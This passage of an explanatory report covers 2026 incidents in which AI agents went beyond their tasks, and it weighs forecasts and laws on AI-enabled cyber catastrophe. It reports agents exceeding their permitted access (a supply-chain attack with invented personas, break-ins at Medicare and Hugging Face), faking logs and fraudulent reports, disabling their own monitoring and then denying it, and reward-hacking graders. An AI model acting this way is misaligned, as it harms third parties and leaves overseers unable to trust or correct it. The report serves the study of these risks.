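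In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people install. It proposed a change to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

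AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so none of them had to escape containment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, an alert about unusual traffic led staff to the problem, and they stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledged that it had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but this seems unlikely because a government institute gains little by announcing that an agent it supervised had attacked strangers. A second testing organisation reported similar cases on the same day, some of them successful, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

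The mistaken instructions about internet access partly excuse the four break-ins by Anthropic's models that the company described in September, but they don't excuse the Medicare breach. The instructions gave the models some reason to treat everything they could reach as part of the test.

| Incident in 2026 | The agent's task | Time until the organisation running it noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
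| Medicare portal, June | Research on medical spending | Up to 54 days | Non-public statistics and parts of internal files read |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | A task in testing | More than two months | One unauthorised payment |
| Hugging Face, July | Hacking test | Eight days after the break-in | Some private data and company credentials taken |
| AISI's test, July | Hacking test | Three days | None found |

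### What the training pauses were for

OpenAI used a two-week pause in some of its training to isolate its test systems better and move staff onto security and alignment. It also wrote stricter emergency rules. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI was concerned about misalignment as well as containment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", thezvi reports. When OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, it said its new safety and security requirements were in place.

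The behaviour continued on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, according to Forlini. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks and that one of them then denied it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports.

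### Two tests of Astra that seem to disagree

OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face behaviour. It placed decoys in a simulated environment, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs. OpenAI reported that Astra never went after them and still solved some of the tasks without cheating.

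On 28 September, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than AISI had seen with earlier OpenAI models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions didn't mention how it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade such use.

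The drop from 12% to 0.4% probably explains much of the apparent conflict. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect explicit restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. Astra seems to have become very good at obeying stated limits, but to have remained much less reliable about limits that a sensible person would take for granted. AISI's July test had the same gap. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but didn't explain how agents could use the open internet.

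The tests also gave models different opportunities to misbehave. A model that has learned not to interfere with its test environment might still interfere with a stranger's software project. OpenAI designed the decoys around an incident it had already studied, so the test was more likely to catch a repeat of that incident than a new kind of misbehaviour. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

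How much a score of zero means also depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test, which its announcement doesn't give. After 100 runs without an attempt, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Writing the prohibition down is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and seems to prevent about 97% of the attacks. But nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, and even a 0.4% rate of attempted attacks is uncomfortable at the scale developers work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and at that rate 10,000 agents would attempt about 40 attacks.

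### Persistence, poor judgement or a warning

The mildest explanation is that the agents were too persistent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This explanation fits well with the role of impossible tasks and with the Medicare agent's move to a second target after failing at the first. But AISI saw unsanctioned attacks even in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Persistence also doesn't easily explain why some agents at OpenAI risked failing their own tasks to help the others cheat.

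Another possibility is that agents don't understand their limits. AISI's simulations support this, because a clear rule made a large difference. The agent that treated "GO" as permission was also badly confused about who could authorise it. However, plenty of agents correctly identified the limit in their reasoning and crossed it anyway, so better explanations of the rules wouldn't have been enough for them.

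The more worrying explanation is that training had taught the models to cheat. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct despite how the agent had got the data. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued in September that cheating becomes more likely whenever a scoring program fails to detect it and rewards it.

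If Bengio is right, more capable models could learn more elaborate ways to cheat unless graders improve at least as fast. There were hints of this at OpenAI, where agents had faked part of the log of their own actions in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied. The fakes were small and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people. But an agent trying to deceive people could use the same methods.

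Training probably made the models persistent and willing to cheat, impossible tasks gave them a reason to cheat, and vague instructions didn't clearly forbid it. None of the evidence suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or had a lasting plan to gain power. Some refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair because hundreds of agents worked together on something no person had directed them to do.

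### The same conduct with more at stake

An agent can cause damage without bad intentions. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used the internal software service so heavily that it stopped working. This was a nuisance in a research laboratory, but people could get hurt if agents overloaded a hospital's records system or the network a water company uses to monitor its pumps.

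The agents also interfered with one another. One posted on the message board that another's programs were blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Such interference would be far more dangerous if two agents were sending conflicting commands to the same electrical equipment.

A supply-chain attack could spread the damage much further. NotPetya started from the servers of one small software firm, and Mythos 5 tried to gain a similar kind of foothold by slipping code into an open-source project. Its goal was to finish a test, and it had no reason to wipe anyone's computers. But malicious code in a popular project could reach thousands of organisations, and some of their systems might fail in ways the agent hadn't anticipated. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

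These incidents are still far from severe harm. An agent looking for an answer usually has no reason to continue once it finds one, and engineers can often restore a damaged service by hand. To cause thousands of deaths, an agent would have to reach dangerous equipment, misuse it badly and keep doing so despite people's attempts to stop it. The incidents are better evidence of the risk of serious accidents than of the risk of catastrophe.

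That could change as organisations connect agents to physical systems. The attacker in Monterrey never got past the gateway to the water utility's controls, but an agent that schedules maintenance for a utility might have access beyond that gateway from the start. Giving the agent read-only access would be a sensible precaution, but the agents at OpenAI also started with restricted access and found ways to get more.

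## What limited harm so far proves, and what would change the verdict

Nobody has reported severe harm from an AI-assisted attack or from an agent's unsanctioned action. How strongly this supports the conclusion that current models can't cause such harm depends on how soon a catastrophe would probably have happened if they could.

How much a year without a catastrophic cyberattack should reassure someone depends on how likely dangerous models are to produce one in that time. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that current models make such an attack possible. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, the models are dangerous in 300. If dangerous models have a 5% chance of producing a catastrophe within a year, 15 of those 300 worlds suffer one. After a quiet year, 285 dangerous worlds remain out of 985, so the person's belief should fall only to about 29%. If the chance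 of a catastrophe is instead 60%, 180 worlds suffer one, 120 dangerous worlds remain out of 820, and the belief should fall to about 15%.

Two people who start with the same belief can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same year without a catastrophe. They disagree about whether the second figure, the chance of a catastrophe within a year if one is possible, is closer to 5% or 60%.

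The strongest models have been public for less than a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so by early December the public had used it for three months. If the danger is constant over time, three quiet months would lower a 30% belief to 29.7% on the 5% assumption and to about 25% on the 60% assumption. When a more capable model is released, the count of quiet months largely has to start again.

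Some people predicted that harm would be limited at first. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...* (2023) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Someone who gave it 1% but feared later models had no reason to change their mind.

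### What forecasters expect

The closest thing to a published estimate of the second figure is in Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They then asked how likely this would be if AI could enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the powerful exploits such worms need, given three months of full-time work.

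The median expert's estimate rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's from about 5% to 15%. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that AI already gave hackers this ability. After a year without such a worm, their estimate would fall to about 22% using the experts' figures, or 28% using the superforecasters'.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and $10 billion is a twentieth of the minimum for severe harm. The question also assumed a model that anyone could download and that had no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti did not think this condition had been met when they wrote, because no version of Mythos was publicly available without strong cyber safeguards. A quiet 2026 would therefore not have tested their scenario. They found it hard to rule out that an unprotected open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition.

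*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, gives a more alarming estimate for a broader danger. It polled 272 AI experts in late 2025. Those who assessed weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures. The survey defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or social harm on a comparable scale.

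That category includes biological and nuclear weapons, so a figure for cyberattacks alone would be lower. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with those measures, which suggests that the format encouraged high answers. Even if the 21% is right, it comes to only about 4.6% a year when spread evenly over five years, so people who accept it should still expect most years to pass without a catastrophe.

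The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts and superforecasters from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16% to 18% by then. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

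The same survey asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. Someone with these forecasts expects serious accidents or attacks but thinks the worst outcomes are unlikely in the near term, which is close to the moderate view.

Older assessments are less useful for judging the latest models. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review published in February, predates Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti cite it as evidence that models were rapidly getting better at finding flaws, but they say models remained much worse at turning those flaws into working exploits until Mythos was released. The lack of a catastrophe in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

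### Why a catastrophe may remain unlikely

The most detailed case for the moderate view concerns physical damage. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in harm. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst known cyberattack on a grid. Figures from Ukraine's 2015 blackout are roughly consistent with that ratio, since it came to at most 1.35 million customer-hours, compared with 16.8 billion person-hours for 100 million people without power for a week.

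Van der Merwe found no single technical skill that would make such an attack possible. The attackers would have to coordinate many abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets. Even with a model that is superb at finding flaws, they would still have to do most of that work. But he thinks a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier, so this argument is much less reassuring about disasters below the level of severe harm.

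Attackers' aims also matter. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack, but van der Merwe thinks that fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them outside active conflict. If so, AI adds little to the danger they pose in peacetime. This is less reassuring during a war, and it doesn't apply to people who don't expect to be caught. Halstead and Righetti note that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of computers. Better security later made this much harder. If AI makes releasing such worms easy again, some people will probably do it.

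Defenders can use the same models. Halstead and Righetti think this may favour defence in the longer run, because software companies can find and fix flaws before they release a product. They suggest the benefits might begin 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool arrives. In the short run they expect the risk to rise, since AI can write a patch quickly but can't make millions of users install it. They estimate that this dangerous period lasts between two weeks and three months. If stronger models keep arriving every few months, one such period could begin soon after the last ends.

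*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues more generally that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than models' abilities will. This supports the moderate view insofar as attackers also need to plan, recruit and coordinate. But hospitals and water companies also change slowly, which leaves them exposed for longer. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these limits as a reason to relax. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence.

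These arguments directly support the residual-risk claim, but they weaken the quiet record as evidence for the capability claim. If attackers' aims and the difficulty of coordination prevent a catastrophe even when models could help cause one, then the second figure in the example is low, and the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that models are too weak to help.

### Why a quiet record may mislead

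Halstead and Righetti expect the damage from worms to be heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous attacks account for most of the total. Luck has also limited past losses. WannaCry's creators accidentally included a way to switch it off, which stopped the attack after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have caused around $100 billion of damage.

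By one count, two worms caused at least $1 billion of damage each between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year. If AI tripled that rate, any given year would still have a 61% chance of passing without such a worm, so a large increase in danger could go unnoticed for several years.

Harm can also build up without any single disaster. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, point out that developers' safety frameworks focus mostly on large single events, while cybercrime does its damage through many smaller ones. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, so a 20% increase would add $100 billion. But its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is wide enough that AI could add $100 billion a year before anyone could clearly see it in the total. That would be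 terrible, but it might not refute the moderate view, which is mainly about sudden or irreversible disasters.

The most serious objection concerns open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on cyber tasks, their safeguards barely hindered the tests. Limited harm from today's closed models is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when anyone can run equally capable models privately. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought safeguards on closed models would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would give defenders enough time.

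Developers may also revise their thresholds as models approach them. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February, it dropped its pause commitment. In a commentary for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worried that this made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, which would have required it to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It removed cyber operations from the policy without giving a reason. Williams and Freund guess that the company may have come to think cyber risks are unlikely to be catastrophic.

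A verdict of "not catastrophic" is less reassuring when the company giving it can change the threshold. But strict thresholds can also distort verdicts. Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund ended up more positive about the rewritten policy, partly because they preferred honesty about such limits to promises the company wouldn't keep. The criticism that companies can change their own thresholds applies less to OpenAI, which rated Astra Critical under the existing definition and accepted some delay and expense.

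### Events that would change the verdict

Sustained disruption of critical infrastructure by AI agents would be strong evidence against the moderate view. Parts of this have already happened separately. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026. The hackers affected water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks.

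These attacks went further than the campaigns that Anthropic and Google described, because they affected a physical service. They would score 2 for infrastructure on the scale used for those campaigns. But one AI-generated script doesn't make an attack AI-led, and experts told Sabin that AI was mostly reducing the time and expertise attackers needed to exploit old weaknesses. Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider electricity supply, but she gives no evidence that AI was involved.

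In November, AI agents played a larger part in attacks that caused less disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks that used AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and the two that succeeded caused no major disruption. The same week, Britain's NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had taken internet-facing services offline.

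Models are also getting better at planning attacks on industrial equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model did so in 36%. The models didn't carry out their plans, so the test didn't measure whether they could handle real equipment or the engineers running it. But the results weaken the argument that attackers will lack the specialist knowledge to plan an attack.

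| Event | Effect on the moderate view | Has it happened by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents disrupt power, water or hospitals for weeks | Strongly against | No; only brief disruption with some AI help, and agent-led break-ins without major disruption |
| An AI-assisted worm causes at least $10 billion of damage | Against, though still short of severe harm | No known case |
| An open-weight model reaches the Critical level | Strongly against the residual-risk claim | Nobody has shown this |
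| A model takes over a hardened network while a security team tries to stop it | Against, especially if it works repeatedly | Not in AISI's published tests, which had no live defenders |
| Thieves take a Critical model, or attackers find a lasting way past its safeguards | Strongly against the residual-risk claim | No known case |
| Security teams repeatedly stop the strongest models in realistic tests | In favour | No such result from AISI |
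| For two years, owners patch serious flaws faster than attackers exploit them | In favour | No; discovery is still far ahead of repair |
| A Critical-level open-weight model circulates for several years without a disaster | Strongly in favour | It could not have happened yet |

The two-year period in the table is a judgement. Results from a shorter period might only reflect attackers being slow to adopt new tools. The test should also compare when owners patch with when attackers attack, because a fall in newly discovered flaws could just mean that researchers had stopped looking.

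The last event would be the best evidence for the moderate view because it would remove the main reason for discounting a quiet record. With no safeguards on the model and many more people able to use it, the second figure in the example would be higher, so each quiet year would be stronger evidence. Nobody should release such a model just to test this, but a developer may release one for other reasons.

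### What developers have to report

Two state laws could bring some of these events to light. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act covers four kinds of incident:

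- Harm from a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

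New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. As amended, it closely follows California's law.

These duties would probably cover an attack in which agents disrupted hospitals without human oversight and killed more than 50 people. They could easily fail to cover a $10 billion worm if criminals directed the model at each stage, because California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes such attacks. The theft of a Critical model would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it led to death or injury, and by then a warning would be much less useful.

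The agent incidents of 2026 also show how hard the threshold is to meet. No deaths or injuries are known to have resulted from the Medicare or Hugging Face break-ins, so neither seems to fit the loss-of-control category. The agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring come closer to fitting the deception category, because one of them then denied doing it. Their conduct would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk to count, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

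Open-weight models create another gap, because their developers usually can't see what people do with downloaded copies and neither Act requires victims to report attacks. Other laws may require some victims to report, but the smaller Swiss companies came forward voluntarily. There would be fewer confirmed cases if they hadn't.

SB 53 does require some disclosure before anything goes wrong. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new frontier models, and must regularly send confidential summaries to the state about the risks from models they use internally. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly similar information to the confidential summaries. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer whose model beat a live security team in a test might have to mention it in its summaries, but the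 result alone would not be a reportable incident.

The public may learn little from the incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. The reports are even less likely to provide evidence for the moderate view, because neither law requires developers to count the attacks that defenders stopped or the flaws that owners patched in time.
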